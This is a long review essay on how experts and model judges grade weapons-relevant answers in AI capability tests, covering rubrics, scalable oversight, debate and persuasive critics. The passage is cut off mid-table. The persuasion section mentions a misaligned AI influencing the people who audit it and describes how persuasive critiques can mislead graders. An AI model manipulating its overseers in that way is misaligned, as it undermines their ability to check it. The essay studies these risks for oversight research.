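# Whether AI-assisted grading raises the limit set by human experts or only moves it

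## How weapons-relevant answers are graded, and where the limit lies

Before they release a large language model, AI companies commonly test whether it could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Government institutes and outside organisations run similar tests. The testers give the model (the candidate) questions or tasks, grade its answers, and compare the grades with a threshold or with the results of human specialists. Their main concern is uplift, which is how much further a person gets towards a harmful goal with the model than without it. Grades are indirect evidence of uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a laboratory trial with novices, warns that strong scores on knowledge tests may overestimate a model's effect on practical laboratory work.

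Specialists have graded answers themselves or written answer keys for others to apply. The models being tested now outscore many of those specialists, and evaluators have begun to use a second language model, called a model judge, as the grader. It is unsettled whether a model judge can assess answers that no specialist could, or whether the limit only moves to what the judge knows and to the keys that specialists wrote for it.

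### From multiple choice to written answers

A short script can score a multiple-choice test by comparing letters. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that open-ended questions with many valid answers give a much fuller picture of what a model can do, but are hard to write and hard to grade automatically. *Long-Form Tasks*, by their colleagues Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, examines how useful a model is as a scientific assistant. That depends on how well the model fits complex knowledge to the user's situation, which sets of short questions hardly test.

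The biosecurity organisation SecureBio had a related complaint about exam-style tests. Much of laboratory work is finding out why an experiment failed. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, researchers learn how to do this more from colleagues, in lab meetings and hallway conversations, than from textbooks.

To turn a written answer into a number, evaluators need a standard to hold it against. One kind is the reference answer, which its writers take to be correct. The other is the rubric, a list of points that an answer must contain or avoid, with the credit for each. Suppose a rubric has n items and item i carries w_i points. The grader enters x_i = 1 if the answer satisfies the item and 0 if it does not, and the score is

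(w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_n·x_n) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n).

The evaluators then compare the score with their threshold. The grader supplies only the x's, the marks for each item. Whoever wrote the rubric has already chosen the items and their weights, and so has decided much of the result before the candidate answers.

Evaluators can arrange the grading in four ways. An expert can grade alone, from their own knowledge. A model judge can grade with a rubric or reference answer. A model judge can also grade without either, using only its own knowledge and perhaps a search tool. In assisted grading, a human gives the grade after reading a model's critique, argument or draft verdict. Any of these graders can pass a wrong answer (a false pass) or fail a right one (a false fail). In a weapons test, a false pass makes the candidate look more dangerous than it is, while a false fail hides something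 it can do.

### An enzyme protocol, graded

A harmless example shows where grading depends on the grader's knowledge. An evaluator asks for a protocol for purifying lysozyme, a common antibacterial enzyme, from hen egg white. A good answer describes roughly these steps. The chemist dilutes the egg white in a buffer (a solution that keeps the acidity steady) at about pH 9 and filters it. At that pH, lysozyme is positively charged and most other egg-white proteins are negatively charged, so a column of negatively charged beads (a cation exchanger) holds the lysozyme and lets most of the rest run through. The chemist then releases the lysozyme with salty buffer, measures how fast the product clears a cloudy suspension of bacterial cells, per milligram of protein, and compares that with the raw egg white.

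A hypothetical rubric for this gives two points for a cation exchanger, two for a buffer below about pH 11 (above which lysozyme loses its positive charge), one for release with salt and two for the activity measurement. Its writer also takes off two points if the protocol heats the sample, because heat might destroy the enzyme. Five things a candidate might write test the grader in different ways.

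| What the candidate writes | What the grader has to know | Whether the rubric supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| A buffer of pH 9 | Lysozyme keeps its positive charge below about pH 11 | Yes: the grader only compares two numbers |
| A "CM column", without the words "cation exchanger" | CM columns are cation exchangers | No |
| No column; lysozyme crystallises out of salted egg white | This is an old method and it works | No: a literal reading costs three points |
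| A short heating step in mild acid | Lysozyme survives it, while other proteins clump and drop out | No: the rubric is wrong |
| Undiluted egg white straight onto the column | Egg white is thick and will clog the column | No item covers it |

Only the first row is clerical. In the second and third, the grader has to recognise something the rubric writer did not spell out, and in the fifth, something the writer never thought of. In the fourth, a judge that follows the rubric faithfully gives a sound protocol 5 points out of 7, a score of 0.71, instead of the full 7. To score it correctly, the judge has to depart from the rubric, and the evaluators then have to decide whether to trust its score.

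An expert grading alone needs the knowledge in every row, as does a model judge without an answer key. In assisted grading, the model might point out that lysozyme tolerates heat, and the expert could look that up in five minutes. Someone could also run the column in an afternoon. Neither check is easy to apply to the answers that matter in a weapons test.

### The grading ceiling, and three ways to raise it

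The grading ceiling is the level of answer quality above which a grader can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones, or better answers from worse. A chemist who purified lysozyme once as a student can tell a workable protocol from a hopeless one, but may not know which of two workable protocols gives the purer product. The ceiling depends on the subject, how much time the grader has, and what the grader may consult.

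Benchmark saturation is a different problem, though the two often occur together. According to *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a benchmark is saturated when scores no longer reliably distinguish the leading models and those models are close to the highest possible score. This can happen even when the answer key is flawless, because the questions have become too easy. A grader can also lack the expertise to judge the answers on a test where the models' scores are still far apart.

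"Raising" the limit with AI can mean grading more answers, grading more consistently, or grading correctly what experts cannot. The dispute is about the third. Nobody seriously doubts that model judges can grade more answers, since they can read thousands in the time an expert needs for a few. Whether the same answer gets the same verdict on different days or from different graders is mostly a matter of measurement. Neither speed nor consistency implies correctness. A judge that deducts two points for every heated lysozyme sample is fast and perfectly consistent, whether or not the deduction is right.

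### Specialists outscored in their own fields

The best-known evidence that specialists are struggling comes from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (the average was just under six), and 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experimental problem and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions double-blind. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, leaving 322, of which 221 include an image. The test concentrates on dual-use methods, which can be used for vaccine research or misused, and omits a small amount of material that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

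SecureBio had virologists answer subsets of the test tailored to their stated areas of expertise, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the leading model in 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test. Because these scores cover different sets of questions, the fairer comparison is on matched subsets, where o3 beat 94% of the virologists. The scoring is also harsh, because the multiple-response format requires picking out every correct statement, and misjudging one can lose the whole question.

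The virologists' failure to match the answer key doesn't directly show that they can't grade o3, because many people can recognise a solution they could not have produced. Virologists also wrote the key. SecureBio thinks each answer in it records a consensus among a few experts, which individuals are worse than expected at finding and models are surprisingly good at finding because they have absorbed knowledge scattered across the whole field. If so, a reviewed key is well above what one specialist can reach unaided in a short sitting. An expert would then be poorly placed to grade alone, but a group of experts with time to argue may be fairly well placed.

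SecureBio reports that in a few cases models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer keys, which led the team to consider how to measure progress once "expert knowledge stops being a reliable yardstick". These cases matter more for the grading limit than the headline percentages do. A model that contradicts the key may have found an error in it, or several models may have picked up the same misconception from the same literature, but the score counts the answers as wrong either way.

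In a February 2026 study of novices, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that "even human experts can no longer reliably evaluate LLM performance". Their study was careful, but it did not test that claim. Fifty-seven people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on eight sets of biology tasks, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten had non-technical backgrounds and alternated between using language models and using internet search only. The other 47 had technical training and could program, and the researchers assigned each of them to one condition. With models, the odds of a right answer were 4.16 times as high, and adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%.

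Four of the task sets had expert scores, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The novices scored 0.277 against the experts' 0.222 on VCT, and 0.413 against 0.310 on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The experts scored higher on the fourth, a molecular biology test, by 0.325 to 0.253. The comparison is somewhat tilted toward the novices, who had up to an hour and a half per question on these tests, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. Models alone often did better than novices with models.

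These results measure how well people and models answer questions. The researchers did not have experts grade models' answers and then check those grades. The remark about evaluation appears in the introduction, without a citation, as a reason why people will find it hard to learn to use models well. Yet the study depends on sound expert judgement, because Zhang and colleagues had to trust the answer keys to conclude that models beat experts. The remark is a plausible inference from models outscoring experts, and it may be correct, but the study doesn't test it.

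In the last part of a long virology task in the study, the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for human participants. That section accounted for three of the ten rubric criteria, so they scored the humans on the other seven and the models on all ten. They caution that the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable.

Newer comparisons show a wider gap between models and experts. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on VCT when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, above every specialist who had taken the test. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported 0.59 for that model and 0.56 for the company's Claude Mythos 5. These comparisons still use the expert average of 22.1% from the original test, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that human reference scores of this kind come from subsets chosen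 for each expert.

The pattern extends beyond virology questions. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models rapidly overtaking expert baselines across the areas it covers. For chemistry and biology, the institute compared models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols, a task much closer to the lysozyme case than a list of true-or-false statements. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Bryce Cai (2025) of SecureBio said that many biology tests were "pretty much saturated" and that testing beyond the level of human experts would need new tools.

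### Who does the grading in 2026

Practice varies considerably between evaluators, and outsiders cannot always see it. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria for how developers should describe their chemical and biological tests. According to the standard, a model report that misses any of them gives too little information for independent scrutiny.

Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 with automated tests only, reasoning that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5. It ran no sessions with expert testers and no uplift trials. The models tested included a version with safeguards off, which lacks the refusals that public users meet. On two long virology tasks, where the threshold for what Anthropic calls notable capability was 0.80, Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872. The first score is only 0.002 above the threshold, so it could have fallen below if another grader had marked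 a single rubric item differently. Another test measured whether the model could get DNA orders past suppliers' screening. Anthropic notes that some of the test's criteria vary between models because of the grading protocol itself, and it is not confident that differences in score reflect differences in real ability.

Two other tests in the same document have a more reliable standard, because they scored answers against measured function rather than a grader's opinion of the biology. In one, models predicted a measured property of RNA sequences and designed new sequences to score highly on it. In the other, they predicted whether modified shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble.

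Anthropic did not treat the scores as final. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on much of the automated set, but the company judged it the weaker model for this kind of work, partly because of a small experiment in which models ran a 24-hour protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. One of Opus 5's two runs delivered 17 and the other delivered none. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not repeated the experiment at scale.

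SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 uses several kinds of grading. VCT and its sister tests need no judgement at scoring time, because a program checks which statements the candidate selected. World Class Biology has 96 free-response questions on knowledge that only a handful of leading experts have, and SecureBio grades the answers by what they must and must not include. Few graders could mark such answers unaided, so the rubric has to contain nearly all the expertise. In a set of protein-design tasks, SecureBio had a model grade the candidate's written plan against a rubric of necessary steps and useful technical details. Answers to most of the other tasks in that set can be compared with something definite, such as a reference file or a list of suitable tools.

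Experts also read the candidate's output directly. Three PhD scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory work talked with two versions of GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours. In one exchange, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a completed but unpublished follow-up study. The expert could grade the proposal confidently because that study served as a reference answer. The scientists also caught the model misreading a paper and defending its misreading until they pointed out the error. A check for required steps would not have caught this. However, refusals hindered the testing, and the scientists could not establish the limits of the model's knowledge in two of their three specialties.

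Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran the largest exercise in purely human grading, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The team, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, had 527 non-experts write attack plans on paper, with or without access to a pre-release model. The graders were 46 technical experts and 32 operational ones, the latter from fields such as terrorism research, the military and law enforcement. Some technical experts graded both the radiological and the nuclear plans, and the whole panel had 67 people.

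None of the graders knew whether the writer of a plan had used the model. Two technical and two operational experts scored each plan independently. If two scores differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points, an adjudicator added another score, and the researchers averaged the results. This design deals well with carelessness and favouritism towards AI, but it can do little about a mistake that all the graders share.

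The experts also rated each model-assisted plan on a four-step scale, from far short of expert level up to "Beyond Expert-Level". The share of plans that reached expert level or higher ranged from 19% (biological) to 69% (chemical). An expert can justifiably give the top mark to a plan that contains something new to them if they can follow and confirm it. If they can't confirm it, they may not be able to tell a brilliant step from a fluent mistake. The guidelines required graders to lower the score for errors without listing which steps were wrong or why. This is prudent, since a corrected attack plan would be hazardous (detailed rubrics raise a similar worry), but it means later reviewers can't see the reasons for a score.

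The biological results show how much can depend on the choice of grader. For the model-assisted plans, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while operational experts put it at 19.6%. The threshold was 4%. Gupta and colleagues had decided to use the lower of the two averages, so the biological domain stayed under the threshold; the operational experts' average would have put it well over. Nobody can find out which group was closer, because nobody is allowed to carry out the plans, and the researchers call the grades projective.

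Human grading on this scale is expensive, and the paper suggests that AI systems might in future give preliminary scores for experts to validate. Evaluators would first have to calibrate such a pipeline carefully against grading done entirely by humans. That check is sensible if the aim is to save expert time, but human grades would be an unreliable standard for plans beyond the experts' own ability.

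## The view that model judges take assessors past expert skill

Years before models began to beat specialists on virology questions, researchers were preparing for AI systems that people could no longer grade unaided. They call the problem of supervising a system that outperforms its supervisors "scalable oversight". Most of their proposals have AI help with the grading, so that a verdict starts from an expert's own skill but isn't limited by it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) argued that models had already passed the point at which typical people can consistently evaluate their output without help, and that models would keep getting smarter while people would not.

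### Why a helped expert might see further

Checking an answer can take much less work than producing it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, borrow this idea from the theory of computation, and one of their test tasks, the puzzle 3-SAT, is a clean example of it. The solver gets a list of clauses such as "not g, or f, or a" and has to set every letter to true or false so that each clause contains at least one true item. Nine letters allow 2^9 = 512 settings, and every further letter doubles the number. A grader can check a proposed setting by reading the list once, and can check a complaint about it by reading a single clause. If g is true while f and a are false, the example clause fails, which makes the whole answer wrong.

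A critique puts this asymmetry to use. A tired chemist might read past the undiluted egg white in a lysozyme protocol, yet agree at once when a model points out that it will clog the column. Call F the flaws an expert would find alone, K the flaws the expert can confirm once someone points them out, and M the flaws the model can put into words. Everything in F is also in K. Assisted grading can then catch

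F ∪ (K ∩ M),

which is whatever the expert finds alone, plus whatever the model names and the expert confirms. The grading ceiling rises whenever the model names something that lies in K but outside F. It can't rise beyond K unless the model also teaches the expert something, for instance by explaining the chemistry or finding the right paper. A model judge grading alone can act on flaws outside K, but then the expert has no way of confirming them.

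Some verdicts are too large to confirm in one go, so the proposal is to split them into smaller questions. To judge whether a protocol works, for example, an assessor could check whether lysozyme carries a positive charge at pH 9 and whether the final test measures its activity. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews a growing number of model judges that divide a task into checks themselves, run code or look up documents, and use the findings to reach a verdict. Splitting can miss faults that arise from how the parts combine. A salty buffer doesn't harm lysozyme, and a cation exchanger is the right column, but if the chemist loads the egg white in salty buffer, the lysozyme won't stick to the column.

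Another argument for this view is that models have broader knowledge than any single expert. A weapons-relevant plan can involve microbiology, chemistry, engineering and logistics, which is partly why Gupta and colleagues needed such a large panel. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) observe in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that a language model has memorised far more medical research than any one clinician, although this includes outdated and debunked work.

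Narrow experts can also contribute more than one might think. A specialist who doesn't know the right answer may still be able to rule out an option that falls in their own field, and *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial verdicts. In the simplest case each question has k options, and an expert rules out one of the k − 1 wrong ones, in effect at random. A right answer never matches the ruled-out option, while a wrong answer matches it one time in k − 1. If the candidate's accuracy is A, its answers match the ruled-out options with frequency q = (1 − A)/(k − 1), so

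A = 1 − (k − 1)q.

With four options and matches on 10% of the questions, the candidate's accuracy is 70%, and no expert had to know any of the right answers. But the method requires a fixed list of options, so it doesn't apply directly to a written protocol.

### Critics of summaries and of code

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, ran one of the first experiments on whether critiques help human graders. They trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise summaries. Hired labelers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Labelers with this help found about 50% more flaws. On model-written summaries, they found flaws in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, while labelers working alone found flaws in 54%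 and gave an average rating of 5.6.

A longer list of complaints is better only if the complaints are sound. To test this, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Labelers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it (each figure give or take 5 points), so even with help they missed more than half. The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged the other complaints, and they accepted a similar share of those made with help (71%) and without it (73%). But because the helped labelers complained more, they also made more invalid complaints, about 0.4 per summary compared with about 0.2 on the reported figures.

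Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model's critiques include every flaw it can detect. They had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between the answers in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw. In the second, people judged how valid and serious the model's written critiques were, and the answer with the milder criticism was chosen. If the estimates lead to better choices than the critiques do, the model can tell which answer is worse without being able to explain why.

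The model's bare estimates did better than its critiques on summaries and 3-SAT, and for summaries the gap did not close as the models grew. On addition and a reading exam, the critiques did better. The summary result may partly be an artefact, since the model could have learned to recognise the style of labelers who tended to write flawed summaries. If the gap is real, it matters for the choice between assisted grading and a model judge, because a model judge can use knowledge it can't articulate, while an expert relying on its critiques can't benefit from that knowledge.

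McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, studied computer code instead of summaries, using graders with relevant experience. They trained a critic, CriticGPT, to find errors in Python programs that ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs and describe them, so that they would know where the errors were. Other contractors from the same pool, with a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program. The models caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

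The researchers thought the main reason was that people working alone wrote fewer comments. They ranked missing knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular Python library, second and the difficulty of the bugs third. Much of the gain therefore came from thoroughness, which is useful but different from finding bugs that an expert lacks the knowledge to find. McAleese and colleagues also caution that some people could surely outperform the models they tested.

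Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote critiques about as complete as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented bugs and quibbles. The reviewers helped by discarding false alarms, which graders can only do where they know enough to recognise them.

In a further test, the researchers ran a critic over ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that a first rater had marked as flawless. When the critic claimed to find a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters without critiques lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers where the critic claimed to find a problem, and the experiment didn't independently check whether the second raters were right to agree with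 it.

### Novices measured against experts

Sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is meant to measure how close assisted graders come to people who know more than they do, which neither of those experiments shows. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. The ordinary people work with the model, and the specialists judge the results only at the end. The argument is that if a technique reliably brings non-experts up to the experts' level, people could later use it on problems that no expert can check.

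In 2022, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried a simplified version, with answer keys in place of live specialists. Participants could chat freely with a language model while they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU is a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had at most five minutes per question, too little time to read the whole story.

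| Percentage of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

A person with the model beat both the person alone and the model alone. The share of the distance to expert level that the help covered is

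(helped − alone) / (expert − alone),

which comes to 55% on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. The participants got there partly by splitting and checking. They asked about each answer option separately, as a true-or-false question in a fresh conversation, and looked for contradictions. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then found it in the text. They learned to trust the model on plain facts and to distrust its long chains of reasoning, so each side made up for a weakness of the other.

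The evidence is thin, as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge. Each result rests on four people and 100 questions. A fifth person in each group scored far above the rest when working alone, and above the model, so the researchers excluded both. That was reasonable in a study of non-experts, but it removed the participants who most resembled an expert grader. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which graders at the frontier cannot do. Confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80% with the model's help, slightly more than accuracy did. On the 84 MMLU questions where the group's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, the group was right 81% of the time.

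### Two models argue and a judge decides

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks one. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth against an able opponent looking for flaws.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using hard QuALITY questions. The debaters could read the story and quote from it to the judges, who could not read it themselves. A program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. In the comparison condition, the researchers assigned a single adviser to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The team trained 30 people as judges, kept 21, and collected 953 verdicts in the final phase.

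Without help, human judges chose the correct answer from two options 60% of the time. They reached 78% with one adviser and 88% with a debate, close to the 89% that earlier researchers had reported for people who could read the story. Model judges scored 48% without help, 54% with one adviser and 76% with a debate. The human judges' confidence was also a fair guide to their accuracy. After ordinary debates, they were at least 75% confident on about two thirds of the questions, and they answered 94% of these correctly.

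These judges lacked only a text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps a judge who is less able than the debaters. They used nine kinds of question, 128 of each, with models in every role. Debate beat the single adviser throughout. On the three tasks where the judge lacked a text, most judges also did better with a debate than unaided. On the others, which included mathematics, logic and very difficult science questions, everyone saw the same material but the judge was weaker, and debate had little or no benefit over working unaided. One of the two mid-strength judges improved on the text-only questions and the other showed no significant change, while the weakest judge did worse with a debate than without.

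### Assistance after 2024

The models in these experiments have long been outdated. Stronger models should make better critics, but they also write answers that are harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues saw both trends in 2022. They found that on summaries, models got better at criticising faster than their answers got harder to criticise, but had no strong reason to think this would hold generally.

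More recent work supports the claim that help can raise accuracy, but the kind of help matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied fact-checking of AI output at Google DeepMind. Using the AI's confidence to decide how to combine its ratings with human ones worked better than relying on either alone. An AI assistant made the human raters more accurate still. They relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict, but trusted it more sensibly when it showed only search results and evidence.

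*Confirmation bias* (2025) is less encouraging. It reports two studies of human judges and concludes that it is hard to give meaningful help to people who already have an answer from an AI system they know is usually but not always right. Assisted graders of frontier models are in this position.

New evidence also suggests that the limit set by unaided people is low. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) compared OpenAI's o3 with 468 crowdworkers as graders of AI assistants' replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3 scored 0.583 against the workers' average, while individual workers scored 0.320 against the average of the others. When the researchers reviewed the disagreements, they tended to side with o3. Crowdworkers, however, lack virologists' expertise. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that on complex questions people gave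 inconsistent verdicts on about a third of answer pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. The best model judges were more consistent, but still failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

Model judges that gather their own evidence seem a natural next step because they need not rely on memory. You et al. compared five of them on three common benchmarks and found uneven gains. They note that these benchmarks mostly measure whether a judge shares people's preferences, so they may be a poor test of how well it finds evidence.

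### From stories and code to weapons tests

An evaluator using these results needs to know what the graders in each experiment lacked and how their improvement was verified.

| Experiment | Graders | What they were short of | How the experimenters knew the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Hired labelers | Mostly attention | Writers recorded the flaws they hid |
| McAleese and colleagues | Python contractors | Thoroughness, sometimes knowledge | Contractors planted the bugs |
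| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | Non-specialists | Specialist knowledge | Answer key |
| Bowman and colleagues, QuALITY | Non-specialists | Time to read | Answer key |
| Khan and colleagues | Trained judges | The story | Answer key |
| Kenton and colleagues | Weaker models | A text on three tasks, ability on six | Answer keys |

An expert grading a weapons-relevant answer has the text and usually enough time to read it. When they fail, it is often because they don't know whether a claim is true. The largest gains in the table come from giving people a text or time they didn't have, so they are little evidence about whether AI help would fix that kind of failure. The MMLU result is the best evidence for the optimistic view, because the model supplied missing knowledge and the participants used it well. But it raised non-specialists only part of the way to expert level, and none of these experiments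 started with experts and took them past their own level.

Assistance can still help experts. An expert panel that reads hundreds of long plans will have lapses of attention and miss things a critic would catch. Experts also have bench experience, whereas a model has only been trained on text about lab work, so the two might complement each other much as the participants and the model did on MMLU. The case for assisted grading is good for flaws that experts overlook but can recognise.

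This view is much weaker where checking an answer is no easier than producing one, which Saunders and colleagues list among the limits of their approach. Their example is climate policy, where judging a proposed solution raises hard economic questions, and judging the answers to those raises further ones. Similarly, a chemist has to run two sensible lysozyme protocols to learn which gives the purer product.

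The experimenters in all these studies could also count mistakes, because they had planted the bugs or had the answer key. McAleese and colleagues planted bugs partly because contractors might struggle to check a critique that makes obscure claims. A weapons test has no planted flaws to count, and obscure claims are often the ones that matter.

A critic looks for faults, so its help mostly pushes grades down. That helps when evaluators worry that bad work will slip through. In a test of weapons capability, however, an expert who accepts an invented fault wrongly fails the work and hides a real capability. Evaluators would therefore also want a model to defend the work, for example by explaining why an odd-looking heating step does no harm. Debate provides for this defense.

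### When the assistant is persuasive

All of this assumes that the expert confirms a flaw because it is real, but they might also confirm it because the model argued well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) make this worry harder to dismiss in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The team, from the University of Oxford, the UK's AI Security Institute and two other universities, ran four experiments with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

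The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had done about eight hours of paid research. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did, and coaching the debaters with the AI's own arguments did not close the gap. When the researchers held the AI to human writing speed and messages of about 50 words, instead of its usual length of almost 300, it did no better than the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to the quantity of information an AI can deliver. This fits earlier studies, which found, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), that factual richness persuades more than tailoring a message to its reader.

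This mechanism is a problem for graders because a good assistant would also write a critique full of technical claims. An expert might check three claims out of twenty and take the rest on trust. Hackenburg and colleagues mention people who audit AI systems among those a misaligned system might try to influence.

Still, their experiments differ from grading. Policy questions have no answer key, so a change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake. The persuaders were told to win people over, whereas an evaluator would tell an assistant to find errors. And the AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less). Specialists grading in their own field may be harder to persuade, though the result gives no reason to think they can't be persuaded. They are probably most easily persuaded on answers near or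 above their grading ceiling, where they have the least knowledge of their own to check the argument against.

Supporters of debate reply that persuasion is dangerous only when one side has it. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a second model found most convincing. Model judges became less accurate as a single adviser grew more persuasive, but more accurate when there were two debaters, because extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. Kenton and colleagues let the stronger model choose which answer to defend. Judges believed a lone adviser about equally often whether it had chosen rightly or wrongly. They were much better at rejecting a wrong choice when an opponent attacked it, though they also rejected more right choices. Kenton's team found only a slight gain in accuracy from stronger debaters,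 so the encouraging trend in Khan's experiment may be due in large part to the stories and the verified quotations.

Other precautions change what the critique contains or when experts see it. Jain and colleagues' result suggests showing experts the evidence but withholding the verdict. Findings on how shorter, slower messages affect persuasion suggest limiting a critique's length and number of claims, though none of these studies tested that on graders. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents, requires reviewers to finish their own assessment before they see the AI's, then shows the two side by side with the supporting passages. Bowman and colleagues support this order by citing earlier research in which teams of people and AI did worse when the AI gave its answer first.

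These safeguards work best when the expert can inspect the evidence behind an argument. Khan's judges could rely on the marked quotations, and the researchers say that without them a debater could have invented another story to fit the wrong answer. They expect scientific debates to need published literature or experimental data for the same purpose, and they warn that a strong model may know things it can't cite. Much of the troubleshooting knowledge that SecureBio set out to test probably can't be cited. If a critic uses such knowledge to object to a protocol, an expert who has met the problem in the lab can confirm it, but other experts can only decide how far to trust the critic.

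## The view that the limit moves to what the judge knows

Checking an answer is easier than finding one in a puzzle like 3-SAT, where everything the grader needs is on the page. Grading answers to factual questions often requires knowledge that isn't on the page. For example, a judge grading a lysozyme protocol without a reference answer has to know already whether a short heating step ruins the enzyme. If a model replaces the expert as judge, the limit on grading therefore moves from what the expert knows to what the model knows.

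To grade a question with one right answer, the judge works out its own answer and compares the candidate's with it. This gives the right verdict when the judge's answer is right, but otherwise the judge fails every candidate that answered correctly and passes any that made the same mistake it did. A judge with no answer of its own can only go by signs such as fluency or confident detail, which wrong answers can have too. On this view, judges should therefore grade well on questions they could have answered themselves and badly on the rest.

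### A test with finance questions

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction with the help of nine analysts at a financial services company. The figures here are from the paper's April 2026 revision. The analysts wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, which took about an hour per question. One question gives the payments on a two-year telephone lease and asks how the lease affects the year's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench, whose reference answers GPT-4 had written. They checked those answers, found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning, and rewrote them.

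Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 responses. The graders marked a response incorrect if it contained any mistake. The researchers set aside the 14% of cases in which the graders reached no consensus or mostly chose "not sure". In the judgments released with *No Free Labels*, for example, one grader marked GPT-4o's second reply in a conversation about a two-stock portfolio incorrect, and the other two weren't sure.

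Five of the six models then served as judges, as the smallest couldn't keep to the required output format. Each judge graded the responses without a reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. Because the judges had also been candidates, the researchers knew which questions each had answered correctly.

They measured agreement with the human graders by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

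κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of responses on which the judge and humans agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each marks a response correct. If they agree on 80% and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
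|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
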